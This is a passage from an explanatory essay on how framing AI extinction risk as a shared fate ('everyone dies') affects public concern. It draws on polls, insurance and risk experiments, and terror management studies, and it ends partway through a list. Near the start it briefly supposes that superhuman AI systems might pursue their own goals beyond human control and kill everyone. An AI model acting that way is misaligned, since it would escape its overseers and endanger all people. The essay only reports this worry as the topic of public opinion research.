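# Shared-Fate Framing and Public Concern About Extinction Risk from AI

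## What a shared-fate message says and how concern is measured

Shared-fate framing presents a danger as one that will strike everybody, including the listener, or nobody. Warnings about extinction risk from artificial intelligence, meaning the chance that AI leads to the death of every human, almost necessarily take this form. They stem from the worry that AI systems far more capable than people could come to pursue their own goals, and that people would be unable to stop them. Someone who hears such a warning learns that they may die and that everybody else may die too. Psychologists, economists and campaigners disagree about how the prospect of everybody else dying affects the listener. It might make the danger feel less serious because nobody is singled out, make it feel more serious because so much would be lost, or make no difference.

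### Two messages

The best-known warning of this kind, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The Center, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, released it on 30 May 2023. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to show how many experts took it seriously.

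The other message is a book title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both the title and the subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, include the reader among those who would die. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both signed the 2023 statement, but their book is far blunter. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die," and they say they do not mean this as hyperbole. They also write that the situation is not hopeless, since nobody has built one yet.

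Both messages are about extinction, but they differ in wording and content. The 2023 statement contains no "you", no date and no probability. Extinction in the year 2300 would fit it, so a reader could agree with every word and still expect to die of natural causes. The book title includes the reader in "everyone" and presents death as certain once a condition is met. That condition also implies a remedy (don't build it), whereas the statement only calls for priority. If a pollster showed one message to half a sample and the other to the rest, a difference in the answers could come from any of these features, so it would reveal very little about the effect of presenting the risk as shared.

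### Being included, being many, dying together

A message like the book title describes a danger that threatens the listener along with an enormous number of other people, and that kills either all of them together or none of them. Ordinary dangers can have some of these features without the others. Smoking threatens the smoker who reads the packet and kills a great many people, but one at a time. An earthquake in a distant country kills many people together but leaves the newspaper reader unharmed. A family in a small plane will live or die together, but only a few people are at risk. From here on, "sharing" means only that the victims die together or not at all.

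Inclusion deserves particular care because people readily exempt themselves. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll reported by TechSpot, 30% of employed Americans were concerned that AI would make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, remarked that people seem readier to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it. A person can consistently expect mass unemployment and still expect to keep their own job, but nobody can consistently expect human extinction within their lifetime and also expect to survive it. A shared-fate message therefore rules out, at least logically, the self-exemption that most warnings about AI allow. If concern rose after such a message, the reason might simply be that listeners had stopped exempting themselves, and the fate of everyone else might have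 played no part.

### A group of 1,000 people

Isolating the effect of shared fate requires holding constant both the listener's own risk and the expected number of deaths. Suppose the listener is one of 1,000 people who each face a 10% chance of death. Their risks can be independent, with chance deciding each person's case separately, or common, with a single chance event deciding whether all 1,000 die or all survive.

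| | Independent risks | Common risk |
|---|---|---|
| Listener's own chance of death | 10% | 10% |
| Expected number of deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Standard deviation | about 9.5 | 300 |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 90% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 10% |
| Expected deaths among the other 999, if the listener dies | about 100 | 999 |
| Expected deaths among the other 999, if the listener survives | about 100 | 0 |

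The standard deviation measures how far the death toll tends to stray from its average. For *N* people who each die with probability *p*, independent risks give a variance of *Np*(1 − *p*), which is 90 here, and so a standard deviation of about 9.5. The toll will nearly always fall between 80 and 120. A common risk gives a variance of *N*²*p*(1 − *p*), or 90,000, and so a standard deviation of 300. The toll is then either 0 or 1,000, never close to the average of 100. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) express the general contrast as the sum of *N* separate yes-or-no variables versus *N* times a single one.

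Most real dangers lie between these extremes. If the fates of any two people in the group have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance becomes *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*], and a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 9.5 to about 95. A pandemic might have a correlation like that. Extinction is the limiting case, with a correlation of 1.

Each person's own risk is the same in both columns. Someone who cared only about their own survival would have no reason to prefer either arrangement, so any difference in concern between the two must come from whether people share the same fate.

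It is not obvious which way the difference should run. Rheinberger and Treich retell a puzzle that the economist Thomas Schelling set in 1968. A family of four must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which has a defect, but no one knows which. Each member's chance of dying is one in four however they divide themselves. If they each take a different aircraft, one of them is certain to die and the other three will mourn. If they fly together, there is a three in four chance that nobody dies, and almost no chance of bereavement. Schelling thought they should fly together. Yet the President and Vice President of the United States travel apart, because the country needs one of them alive. Suppose each flight carried a 10% risk of death, which is unrealistically high but keeps the numbers simple. If they flew together, there would be a 10% chance that both die. Flying apart would reduce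 that to 1%, but there would be an 18% chance that exactly one dies.

So there is a decent reason for each preference. A common risk spares people grief, and it threatens whatever needs survivors in order to continue. Extinction has both features to the fullest extent: nobody would be left to mourn, and nobody would be left to carry anything on. A listener who felt calmer on hearing that everyone would go together would not be making a mistake in arithmetic, and neither would one who felt worse. (Economists call it catastrophe aversion when people prefer many small losses to one large loss with the same expected deaths.)

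The example is limited because its 1,000 people leave some eight billion others outside the group, who will go on having children. When the group is all of humanity, a common risk also threatens future generations, and no experiment on a small group can reproduce that.

Even the part that an experiment can reproduce is hard to get right. "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill you" and "there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, you included" describe the same personal risk, but a listener who hears the first will probably assume that other people are in danger too. Monetary stakes are easier to control. In *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect* (Manghi and Di Cagno, 2025), participants in a laboratory task face a 5% chance of losing everything they have earned so far, and state the most they would pay to cancel that chance. In one condition the loss would fall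 on the participant alone. In the other, the same event would have the same outcome for everybody in the experiment. The design holds the personal stake constant, which matters most, but it may not hold the number of victims constant. If the other participants are safe in the individual condition, the study compares one possible loser with many, whereas the 1,000-person example compares many separate draws with one joint draw.

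### Four things that "concern" can mean

Researchers and pollsters ask about AI risk in ways that sound alike and yield very different numbers. Four outcomes need separate names:

- Judged likelihood is how probable a person thinks the danger is.
- Personal concern is how much a person worries about it.
- Issue priority is how high a person ranks the problem against other problems.
- Support for precaution is backing for measures that reduce the danger at some cost, such as safety rules or slower AI development.

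Different measures of concern can give different results, as one poll shows. In June 2023, days after the extinction statement was released, the research organisation Rethink Priorities questioned 2,407 American adults and adjusted the results to match the population. An estimated 59% agreed with the statement, and the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 15%. Yet 68% worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or less. Taken at face value, these results mean that many people put the chance that AI kills everyone at about one in seven but worried little about it.

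Judgements of likelihood are hard to take at face value, however, because they change with the form of the question. The most common answer in the June poll was around 1%, but a minority of high answers pulled the average up to 26%. In the organisation's previous survey, which offered verbal categories instead of percentages, about 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely", whereas in June only some 13% would have put the chance at exactly zero. Rethink Priorities cautioned that people who answer in probabilities do not necessarily understand what the different figures mean.

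Personal concern depends on the question at least as much. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of the difference between this result and the 68% who hardly worried in 2023 reflects a real change. Rethink Priorities (2025) compared its surveys over time and estimated that a randomly chosen adult in early 2025 had a 57% to 59% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen adult in spring 2023, where 50% would mean no change. That is a modest shift, and much of the remaining gap probably comes from the wording. A question about a threat to human survival brings the threat to mind before respondents answer, while a question about worry in daily life shows whether they were already worried. Neither question is about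 the respondent's own death, so both are rather indirect measures of what a shared-fate message is supposed to affect.

Concern about AI looks much lower when it is measured by issue priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in late May and early June 2026. In it, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is roughly one in thirteen of those who think extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% among all voters. Rounding makes these figures rough, but on this evidence, believing that AI will probably end humanity has almost no bearing on whether a voter treats it as a leading issue. The headline's "don't care" is still too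 strong, because respondents could name only two issues, and someone very worried about AI might still choose prices and health care.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe the same pattern outside the United States. They report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about loss of control over AI, but that the public ranks AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They argue that rank matters because elites and institutions set policy on questions the public ranks low.

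In the September 2026 poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% of the sample must have supported the standards without reporting that concern. They may have had fraud or jobs in mind, or they may just think that powerful products should meet standards. A stronger measure had less support. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

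Agreement with the 2023 statement doesn't fit neatly into any of the four outcomes. It is closest to issue priority, since the statement is about what should be a priority, but a respondent can agree without ranking anything below AI. In a follow-up survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems matter more. Rethink Priorities also warned that agreement might not mean support for specific policies.

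A message can therefore change some measures of concern and leave others unchanged. Imagine a woman who reads that Hinton and Bengio both signed the statement. Because she trusts them, her estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 1% to 10%. She doesn't worry any more than before, since she pictures it happening in some later century, and her top issue is still her rent. But she now tells a pollster that she favours safety testing, an answer that requires nothing of her. Her brother watches a frightening film about AI extinction and sleeps badly for a week, but doesn't change his views on how likely extinction is or what policy should be. An experimenter who measured only worry would conclude that the statement did nothing and that the film worked. The room for change also depends on the starting level. Where 86% already support a measure, even an excellent message can add little, whereas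 an issue priority of 6% could rise a long way.

### The four views

- A danger that everyone shares feels smaller: Friedl, Lima de Miranda and Schmidt (2014), in *Insurance demand and social comparison*, found that people would pay less for insurance when their losses were correlated with other people's, and the claim is about personal concern.
- Reminders of death provoke defence: listeners push away a message as stark as the book title, as Trippenbach and colleagues argue, and this would lower personal concern and perhaps judged likelihood too.
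- People dread catastrophes more: Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic, in *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, note that people react more strongly to rare events that kill many at once than to frequent events that kill many over a longer time, which bears on personal concern and, through it, on support for precaution.
- Remoteness matters more than sharing: extinction from AI seems distant and abstract, so nearer problems crowd it out whether or not everyone would die together, and this is mainly a claim about issue priority.

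For the group of 1,000, the view that shared dangers feel smaller implies less worry under the common risk, while the view that people dread catastrophes more implies more worry about the same outcome. The view about reminders of death does not obviously concern sharing, because a person who faces a separate 10% chance of dying gets the same reminder. It concerns sharing only if the loss of everybody else also removes a comfort that people rely on, such as the thought of living on through their children or their country. If concern depends on remoteness, it should be equal under the two arrangements, provided that both dangers lie equally far in the future.

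## The view that a danger everyone shares feels smaller

A shared danger might feel smaller because people often judge a loss by comparing it with what happened to others. A 5% pay cut, for example, hurts more when colleagues have had a rise than when the whole firm takes the same cut. If all losses work like this, someone who faces an independent risk fears both the loss and being unlucky while others escape, whereas someone who faces a common risk fears only the loss. Because nobody would fare better if AI killed everyone, a person told of that risk might therefore worry less than someone told of a tumour with the same odds.

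Some evidence suggests that feeling at risk depends on comparison. In experiments on disease, participants judged one group's vulnerability by contrast with the rate in another group, and their sense of vulnerability could conflict with rates they knew to be correct. When a danger threatens everyone equally, there is no such contrast.

The idea also has a long history as a consolation. In *On Providence*, the Roman philosopher Seneca calls it a great comfort to be swept along together with the universe. He is writing about fate rather than the end of the world, and says that the necessity that settles how a person lives and dies also binds the gods. His comfort is that nobody is exempt, which is close to the view that a shared danger feels smaller. But he is advising good people who are learning to accept their lot, not describing how most people feel.

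### A model of insurance demand

Many American householders decline flood insurance even at subsidised prices, yet people pay far more than the expected loss to cover small mishaps (Friedl, 2017). In a sample of 50,000 home insurance policies, customers paid an average of $100 extra for a lower deductible (the part of a claim that the customer bears) when the extra cover was worth about $25. The usual explanations are that people misjudge small probabilities or expect the government to bail them out, but the evidence for both is mixed. In a study included in Friedl's doctoral thesis, *Decision Making in Social Contexts*, Friedl, Katharina Lima de Miranda and Ulrich Schmidt propose that people are less willing to insure against a flood because it ruins their neighbours too, while a broken phone affects only its owner.

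Their model has two people, A and B, who start with the same wealth and face the same chance of the same loss. A's satisfaction depends on A's own final wealth, *x*<sub>A</sub>, and on how it compares with B's:

*U*<sub>A</sub> = *x*<sub>A</sub> − *α* · max(*x*<sub>B</sub> − *x*<sub>A</sub>, 0) − *β* · max(*x*<sub>A</sub> − *x*<sub>B</sub>, 0)

Here *α* is how much A dislikes each unit of being behind, and *β* is how much A dislikes each unit of being ahead. Economists call this inequality aversion, and they usually assume that being behind is worse.

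Suppose A and B each have 100 and a 10% chance of losing 50, *α* is 0.5, *β* is 0.25, and B has no insurance. Without insurance, A's expected wealth is 95 whether the risks are independent or common. If the risks are independent, there is a 9% chance that only A loses, which lowers A's satisfaction by a further 25 (0.5 × 50), and a 9% chance that only B loses, which lowers it by 12.5 (0.25 × 50). Together these possibilities reduce the value of A's position from 95 to 91.625. If the risk is common, A and B always end up with equal wealth, so the value stays at 95.

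Now let A buy full cover at a price *c*, which leaves A with 100 − *c* for certain. Nine times in ten B loses nothing and A is behind by *c*. One time in ten B drops to 50 and A is ahead by 50 − *c*. Taking both into account, insurance is worth 98.75 − 1.425*c* to A under either arrangement. The most A would pay is the price at which this equals the value of going without:

- Independent risks: 98.75 − 1.425*c* = 91.625, so *c* = 5.0.
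- Common risk: 98.75 − 1.425*c* = 95, so *c* is about 2.6.

A would pay almost twice as much to escape the independent risk as the common one, although A's chance of loss and the size of the loss are the same in both. Insuring against the common risk creates an inequality that did not exist before. Someone who buys flood insurance is slightly poorer than their uninsured neighbours in every dry year and much richer than them after a flood, and in this model dislikes both. Even if A enjoyed being ahead, A would still pay less to escape the common risk, as long as A enjoyed being ahead less than A hated being behind.

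How much A would pay for insurance depends on whether B insures. If B has already bought cover at a price of 5, B's wealth is 95 whatever happens, so A would pay up to 7.25 whether the risks are common or independent. Under a common risk, it is therefore stable for both to insure or for neither to, and a whole street could end up uninsured. Friedl and his co-authors treat mutual insurance as the only stable outcome under independent risks. Strictly, at a price equal to the expected loss, mutual non-insurance is also stable, but only because each person is indifferent between insuring and not.

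### Three tests with real money

The Kiel economists tested the idea with 149 students, most of whom already knew each other, in eight classroom groups. Each student received €10 and faced a 50% chance of losing it. In four groups, a separate draw decided whether each student lost the money, and in the other four, a single draw decided it for the whole group. Students said whether they would buy full insurance at each of ten prices between €4.00 and €6.25, knowing that one of those prices would apply.

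On average, the students would pay €5.35 for cover against an independent risk and €5.04 against a common one. At a price of €5, equal to the expected loss, 73% bought cover against the independent risk and 56% against the common one. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008), but it is small in money terms, at 31 cents or about 6% of the expected loss. With the *α* and *β* of the worked example and uninsured classmates, the model would predict a common-risk price of about €3.33. The averages are also rough, because 22 students bought at every price and 20 at none, so the price list did not capture how much they would have paid.

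The effect may be largely confined to men. Friedl and his co-authors report that it was stronger for men but still significant for women, yet the coefficients in their combined regression imply that the effect for women was only about a sixth as large. Another chapter of the thesis, written with Patrick Ring and Schmidt, describes a similar game about gains. The analysis included 259 students, who bid for a ticket with a 50% chance of paying €10. Men bid €4.34 when one roll of the die decided the result for every ticket holder and €3.86 when each holder had a separate roll. Women bid €3.93 and €3.86, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenters announced that they would pay everyone publicly, because they expected no effect unless students could compare their winnings. These findings are limited evidence for how people in general respond to a warning.

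*Sharing or gambling*, a paper on risk-taking in social contexts, notes that a later experiment at the University of Warsaw did not reproduce the insurance result. Participants earned 80 złoty, about €20, by reading and assessing an academic paper. They then played 40 rounds in anonymous groups of five. In every round they faced an unknown chance, between 5% and 25%, of losing all the money, and decided whether to buy insurance at each of six prices. One randomly chosen round determined their pay.

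What they would pay, in złoty, depended little on whether losses were linked:

| What participants learned after each round | Independent losses | Correlated losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own result | 24.69 | 24.33 | 0.74 |
| Also how many others had a loss | 23.23 | 19.68 | 0.11 |
| Also how many others had a loss and how many had insurance | 22.27 | 23.36 | 0.56 |

This is weaker evidence against the view than it first appears. The drop from 23.23 to 19.68 is about 15%, a larger proportion than in Kiel, and it comes from a comparison of only 65 people. Losses were also only partly shared. The experimenters made two draws per group in each round and randomly gave each member one of them, so any two members had the same draw only half the time. Strangers at computer terminals also may not envy each other much. Still, participants in the last row knew the most about one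 another, which should have made comparison easiest, and the difference there was the opposite of what the view predicts.

Both experiments rely on the assumption that people dislike ending up worse off than others who took the same gamble. *Social Preferences under Risk* (Gaudeul 2015) tests for this dislike more directly. In one gamble, a coin toss pays two people a dollar each on heads and nothing on tails. In another, heads pays one person and tails pays the other. Each person's chances are the same in both gambles, so anyone who minds losing less when the other person also loses should prefer the first. Gaudeul found little support for this in earlier experiments. A couple reported a dislike of opposite outcomes, others found no sign of it, and some found a mixture of concern for equal chances and concern for equal results. In Gaudeul's own experiment, a significant minority disliked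 gambles with unequal results, even when the screen showed each person's winnings as a share of the pair's total, which was meant to draw attention away from the comparison. So some people have this dislike, but most may not. Friedl and his co-authors also cite an experiment in which people preferred risks to be independent.

### The shared burden effect

Riccardo Manghi and Daniela Di Cagno call this the shared burden effect and have tested it more cleanly. Their definition has shifted from how many people are harmed to whether people share the risk. In their June 2025 working paper, they describe a tendency to take a risk less seriously when it affects a larger part of the community. In the version published in 2026, they define the effect as a fall in what people will pay to remove a loss when the risk is shared, with probabilities and outcomes unchanged.

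The published version also confirms that the design holds the number of potential victims constant. In the individual condition, each of the other participants has a separate 5% chance of losing their money too, so the comparison is the same as in the example of the 1,000 people.

The 91 participants, mostly students at LUISS University in Rome, each had €20 at stake. They stated the most they would pay to remove the risk in each condition, with the conditions in random order. The experimenters then drew a random price between €0 and €20. Participants whose stated maximum exceeded the price paid it and were safe, and the rest faced the risk. Under this rule, nobody gains by misstating what the protection is worth to them.

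Participants offered €2.21 on average to remove the individual risk and €1.92, or 13% less, to remove the collective one. A gap that large was rare when the economists randomly swapped the two labels within each participant's answers 10,000 times (p = 0.006). But participants facing the collective risk still offered nearly twice the expected loss of €1, so sharing the risk made them slightly less cautious but still far from indifferent.

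Several features of the experiment could have widened the gap or even caused it. Each person answered both questions in one sitting, and people who see two nearly identical questions may look for a reason to answer them differently. The phrase "eliminate this collective risk" might also have led some participants to think that one payment would protect the whole room. The paper makes clear that each decision concerned the participant's own exposure, but anyone who misunderstood might have offered less in the hope that somebody else would pay. A loss of €20 is also far less serious than a catastrophe, even if it is nearly everything a student earned that day.

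The explanation is less well supported than the effect. Manghi and Di Cagno suggest that sharing a loss reduces loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. But participants' loss aversion, measured earlier in the session, did not predict how far their offers fell (p = 0.62). The tendency to give small probabilities too much weight came closest to predicting it, with offers falling less among people who did this more, but all the predictors together explained essentially none of the variation.

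They also looked for the effect outside the laboratory game. Participants imagined having €100,000 and said how much they would pay to eliminate the risk of fatal illness or of nuclear war. The average was about €54,500 for fatal illness and €41,700 for nuclear war. The lower figure for nuclear war fits the view that a shared danger feels smaller, but the two dangers differ in many other ways. Someone who thinks fatal illness is much more likely than nuclear war should offer more to eliminate it, and so should someone who can't imagine how a payment would help stop a war.

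### Common illnesses seem milder

Health psychologists have tested a similar idea. In a 1986 experiment, John Jemmott, Peter Ditto and Robert Croyle tested students for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Students who believed that four of the five people in their session had it judged it less serious than students who believed that only one did. The deficiency had no real effects that could explain the difference.

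El-Toukhy found the same pattern across 50 real health conditions, in two questionnaire studies with 70 people each and a reaction-time study with 476. The more common people thought a condition was, the less severe they judged it, but the more likely they thought they were to get it. A belief that a danger is widespread could therefore raise or lower personal concern, depending on which judgement matters more. Group size may also affect judged likelihood by itself. *The effect of target group size on risk judgments and unrealistic optimism* reports that people judge risk to be relatively high for members of large groups.

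People have good reason to expect common conditions to be mild. If four out of five people in a room have a deficiency and all of them look well, the deficiency probably isn't very harmful. A disease that was both common and deadly would be impossible to miss. People may therefore be using prevalence as evidence about severity, rather than taking comfort from the fact that others share the risk. If so, the finding has little bearing on extinction, because a warning that AI will kill everyone already states how severe the danger is.

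This would also help to explain why people who know a condition well don't always show the pattern. In *Examining commonsense epidemiology*, Pogge, Waters and colleagues (2022) asked 349 caregivers of children with asthma about 20 triggers and 19 symptoms. Contrary to the expected link, the triggers and symptoms that seemed more common to caregivers did not seem less serious. A parent who has watched a child struggle for breath already knows how bad an attack is and doesn't need to guess from how often attacks happen. This explanation is conjecture, since the survey didn't compare caregivers with people who had no experience of asthma.

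Pandemic influenza is closer to a shared risk than any of these conditions, and it doesn't fit the pattern. In *Behavioural intentions in response to an influenza pandemic*, respondents rated HIV as the most severe and least likely of several illnesses and the common cold as the least severe and most likely, as the prevalence finding would suggest. But they judged influenza more severe when they considered it as a pandemic, and rated only tuberculosis, a heart attack and HIV as worse. People presumably associate the word "pandemic" with a more dangerous virus as well as a more widespread one, so the result doesn't show that sharing the risk made influenza seem worse. It does show that calling a disease a pandemic need not make it seem milder. Even so, only 5% of respondents said they were constantly scared of a pandemic, and 59% were rarely or never afraid of one.

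### Fear in company

*Pandora's Box* summarises a study that measured fear more directly than prices or severity ratings do. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology sent 156 people in small groups through a haunted house. Over 30 minutes and 17 rooms, the visitors faced mock threats that included suffocation, a speeding car and a firing squad. Wristbands recorded the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with sweat, and the visitors rated their fear before and after on a scale from 1 to 10.

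Haunted house visitors with more friends in their group showed a higher overall level of bodily arousal. If company made a shared threat feel smaller, they should have been calmer. Perhaps fear spreads more readily between people who know each other and notice each other's reactions. The result counts against the view, but excitement also raises arousal. Friends usually visit a haunted house together to enjoy being frightened, and nobody in the group expected to die. Every visitor also went through the threats with other people, so the study compared being with friends to being with strangers, not to being alone.

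### From insurance to extinction

Even if the insurance results were solid, they would concern private policies, which protect the buyer but not the neighbours. Nobody can buy such a policy against extinction. Safety rules or slower AI development would protect everyone or no one, so the comparison model has different implications for them.

Suppose A and B can have a public measure that removes the risk for both at the same cost to each. They then finish level whatever happens, with 100 − *c* apiece. Using the earlier numbers, the most that A would pay is:

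| What A can buy | Independent risks | Common risk |
|---|---|---|
| Private policy, B uninsured | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Private policy, B insured at a price of 5 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Public measure protecting both at equal cost | 8.4 | 5.0 |

Under a common risk, A would pay the full expected loss of 5.0 for the public measure, nearly double the price of the private policy. Weak demand for flood insurance is therefore a poor guide to support for flood defences, let alone for AI safety rules. The view still has some support, however, in that A would pay even more for a public measure against independent risks, because it would also prevent the inequality those risks create.

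Much of that remaining gap requires a loser who is around to envy the winner. A student who loses €10 has to sit next to classmates who kept theirs, but someone who dies does not resent the survivors. If A's resentment at being the only loser drops out of the calculation, the price of the public measure against independent risks falls from 8.4 to 6.1, and the gap shrinks from 3.4 to 1.1. What remains is A's discomfort at coming through when B does not, and when the loss is death that is nearer to grief than to envy. These numbers treat a life as a sum of money, so only their direction deserves attention. They suggest that the mechanism loses most of its force when the danger is fatal and the precaution is public. (Whether people actually contribute to a precaution that others might pay for is a separate problem, and this model leaves it out.)

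Comparison might still affect personal concern, because listeners are alive when they hear the warning. The thought that nobody will escape could bring them some immediate relief, as Seneca hoped, without changing what they would give up to prevent the disaster. The insurance experiments measured prices, which the researchers used to infer how bad the risk seemed, but none measured relief or worry.

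Manghi and Di Cagno conclude from their result that governments should present defence or climate policy as a way to keep the individual safe, since people tend to treat a collective threat as somebody else's problem. That may be good advice about a flood or a distant war, which a listener can expect to survive. A warning like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* already includes the reader among the dead, so the advice is less needed there.

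Whom listeners compare themselves with also matters. Gaudeul observes that losing a job is no less painful when a friend has lost one too, but that a jealous colleague may enjoy keeping his job more if a rival loses theirs. The students in Kiel were comparing themselves with classmates, with €10 at stake. A woman of 25 who hears that AI may kill everyone within ten years might compare herself with her grandparents, who lived into their eighties, and feel cheated. If she has a small daughter who would die too, it is hard to see how sharing the danger could make it feel smaller.

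## The view that reminders of death make people turn away

Many listeners may turn away from a warning about extinction before they compare their fate with anyone else's. Terror management theory, a long-running research programme in social psychology, holds that people defend themselves against thoughts of their own death. Trippenbach and colleagues use the theory to argue that most people will dismiss a message as stark as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, people dismiss it because of the word "dies", and the word "everyone" makes little difference. However, other parts of the theory imply that "everyone" matters a great deal.

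### Terror and its buffers

Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon built the theory in the 1980s on the work of Ernest Becker, an anthropologist who thought the denial of death drives much human activity. According to *Tales from the Crypt* (Solomon, Greenberg and Pyszczynski, 1998), humans want to stay alive, as other animals do, but they are clever enough to know that they will die, possibly at any time and for reasons they can't foresee or control. If this knowledge were constantly on their minds, they would be too frightened to function.

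Two buffers reduce the fear of death. One is a cultural worldview, a set of shared beliefs that makes life seem orderly and meaningful, sets standards of behaviour and offers some kind of immortality to people who meet them. The other is self-esteem, the feeling of meeting those standards. The standards differ from place to place: a farmer might earn self-esteem by growing large pumpkins and an athlete by winning an Olympic medal. Solomon and colleagues trace the link between self-esteem and safety to early childhood, when parents give more affection to a child who behaves well, so the child learns to associate being good with being safe. *Terror Management Theory and the COVID-19 Pandemic* adds close relationships as a third buffer.

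This immortality can be literal, as in heaven or reincarnation, or symbolic. Symbolic immortality is the sense of living on through something that outlasts one's life, such as children, works, a nation or other people's memories. *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting* describes the biological form, in which children connect a person to the future as parents connect that person to the past. An engineer who doesn't believe in an afterlife may still take comfort in her grandchildren and in a bridge she designed.

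*The influence of mortality reminders* explains that, according to the theory, people who are consciously thinking about death try to get rid of the thought by suppressing it, denying or playing down the danger, or making themselves safer. Later, when they have stopped thinking about death but the thought is still easily brought to mind, they defend their worldview and try to feel valuable within it. A smoker who reads a warning on a packet might tell himself that his grandfather smoked until 90, or he might throw the packet away. Half an hour later, having forgotten the warning, he might react more angrily than usual to someone who insults his country.

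The immediate reaction to a reminder of death is the most relevant to a warning about AI, and it includes precaution as well as denial. The theory is therefore consistent with a listener either acting on the warning or ignoring it.

### Twenty-two judges

Researchers usually test the theory by reminding some participants that they will die (mortality salience) and comparing them with participants who got no reminder. Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, tried this on 22 municipal court judges, who thought they were taking part in research on personality and bail decisions. Each judge completed a packet of questionnaires, which for half of them included two open questions about what would happen to them as they physically died and what emotions the thought of their own death aroused.

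All the judges then filled in a mood checklist and read a case file, closely resembling the ones they saw at work, about a woman accused of prostitution. In the file, she had a conviction from six months earlier, and the prosecutor opposed releasing her without bail. Judges who had written about death set bail at $455 on average, while the others set it at $50.

The gap is very large, but with so few judges it is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Rosenblatt and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 78 students and compared the third who disapproved of prostitution most with the third who disapproved least.

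| Average bail | After writing about death | Without the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $455 | $50 |
| Students who disapproved most | $414 | $78 |
| Students who disapproved least | $146 | $118 |

Only the students who already disapproved became much harsher, so the reminder seems to have strengthened the values people held rather than making everyone stricter. Bad mood doesn't explain this result well, since the mood checklist showed no difference between the groups. Students who had written about death also didn't think less of the experimenter who had made them do it.

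In *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II*, Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues (1990) asked Christian students two questions about death before the students rated a Christian and a Jewish stranger. The reminder of death raised ratings of the Christian and lowered ratings of the Jewish stranger. Psychologists call this response worldview defence, in which people warm to those who support their beliefs and turn against those who threaten them.

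### One's own death and the end of everything

The theory can support two opposite expectations about shared-fate framing. On the simpler reading, a warning of extinction is one more reminder of death, so listeners avoid thinking about it as they would a leaflet about heart disease, and the prospect of eight billion other people dying doesn't change that reaction.

On the other reading, extinction should be more threatening than one's own death alone because it would also destroy the buffers. Someone who learns that she has a fatal tumour can still take comfort in her children, her work and her country, all of which will outlast her. Extinction would destroy them too, so she should have a stronger motive to deny that it will happen. A believer in an immortal soul, however, would still have a source of comfort. On this reading, the people who resist the warning should chiefly be those whose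 comfort depends on other people surviving, whereas on the first reading all listeners should resist it.

Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues (2016), in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, tested the second reading in five studies. Danielle Levesque (2016) describes their method on the psychology news site PsyPost. Participants answered questions about their religious beliefs weeks in advance, so that they would not connect those questions with the later session. Then, in what they thought was a study of personality and how people evaluate scientific articles, they read an article predicting the end of humanity. The main outcome was how far they accepted it.

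In the first study, people who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article predicting extinction less than people who did not. Believers might agree more readily with anything scientific, so the second study, with 81 participants, added an article on an unrelated subject. Believers and non-believers accepted the unrelated article about equally, but believers again accepted the prediction of extinction more.

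In the next three studies, by contrast, soul believers became more resistant because Lifshin and colleagues had changed what the believers were thinking about. Most people who expect to go to heaven also want symbolic immortality, which means leaving something behind on Earth, such as a family or a reputation. Unlike a soul, these can't survive the end of the world. In the third study, with 80 participants, some filled in a questionnaire that brought symbolic immortality to mind before they read the article. Believers who did so agreed with the article less than believers who did not.

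The fourth study is the most useful for judging messages about AI. Before reading the article, each of its 144 participants thought about symbolic immortality, their own death or severe dental pain. Believers who had thought about symbolic immortality agreed with the article significantly less than believers in either other group. Thinking about everything that extinction would take away therefore produced more resistance than an ordinary reminder of death did.

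In the last study, with 74 participants, the article put the end of humanity 50 to 200 years away. The researchers wanted to rule out simple concern for friends and family, who would by then have died of other causes. Believers were still more accepting overall, and thoughts of symbolic immortality still made them less so. However, the time frame does not fully rule out concern for family, because a participant aged 20 would be 70 in 50 years and might well have grandchildren in primary school.

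These studies come closer to the question than anything involving judges or strangers, since the participants were reacting to a prediction that everyone would die. They still have serious weaknesses:

- The samples are small. If half of the 80 people in the third study were firm believers, about 20 believers had thought about symbolic immortality and 20 had not. With groups that size, only a difference of around 0.64 standard deviations or more would count as significant, which is large for a short questionnaire.
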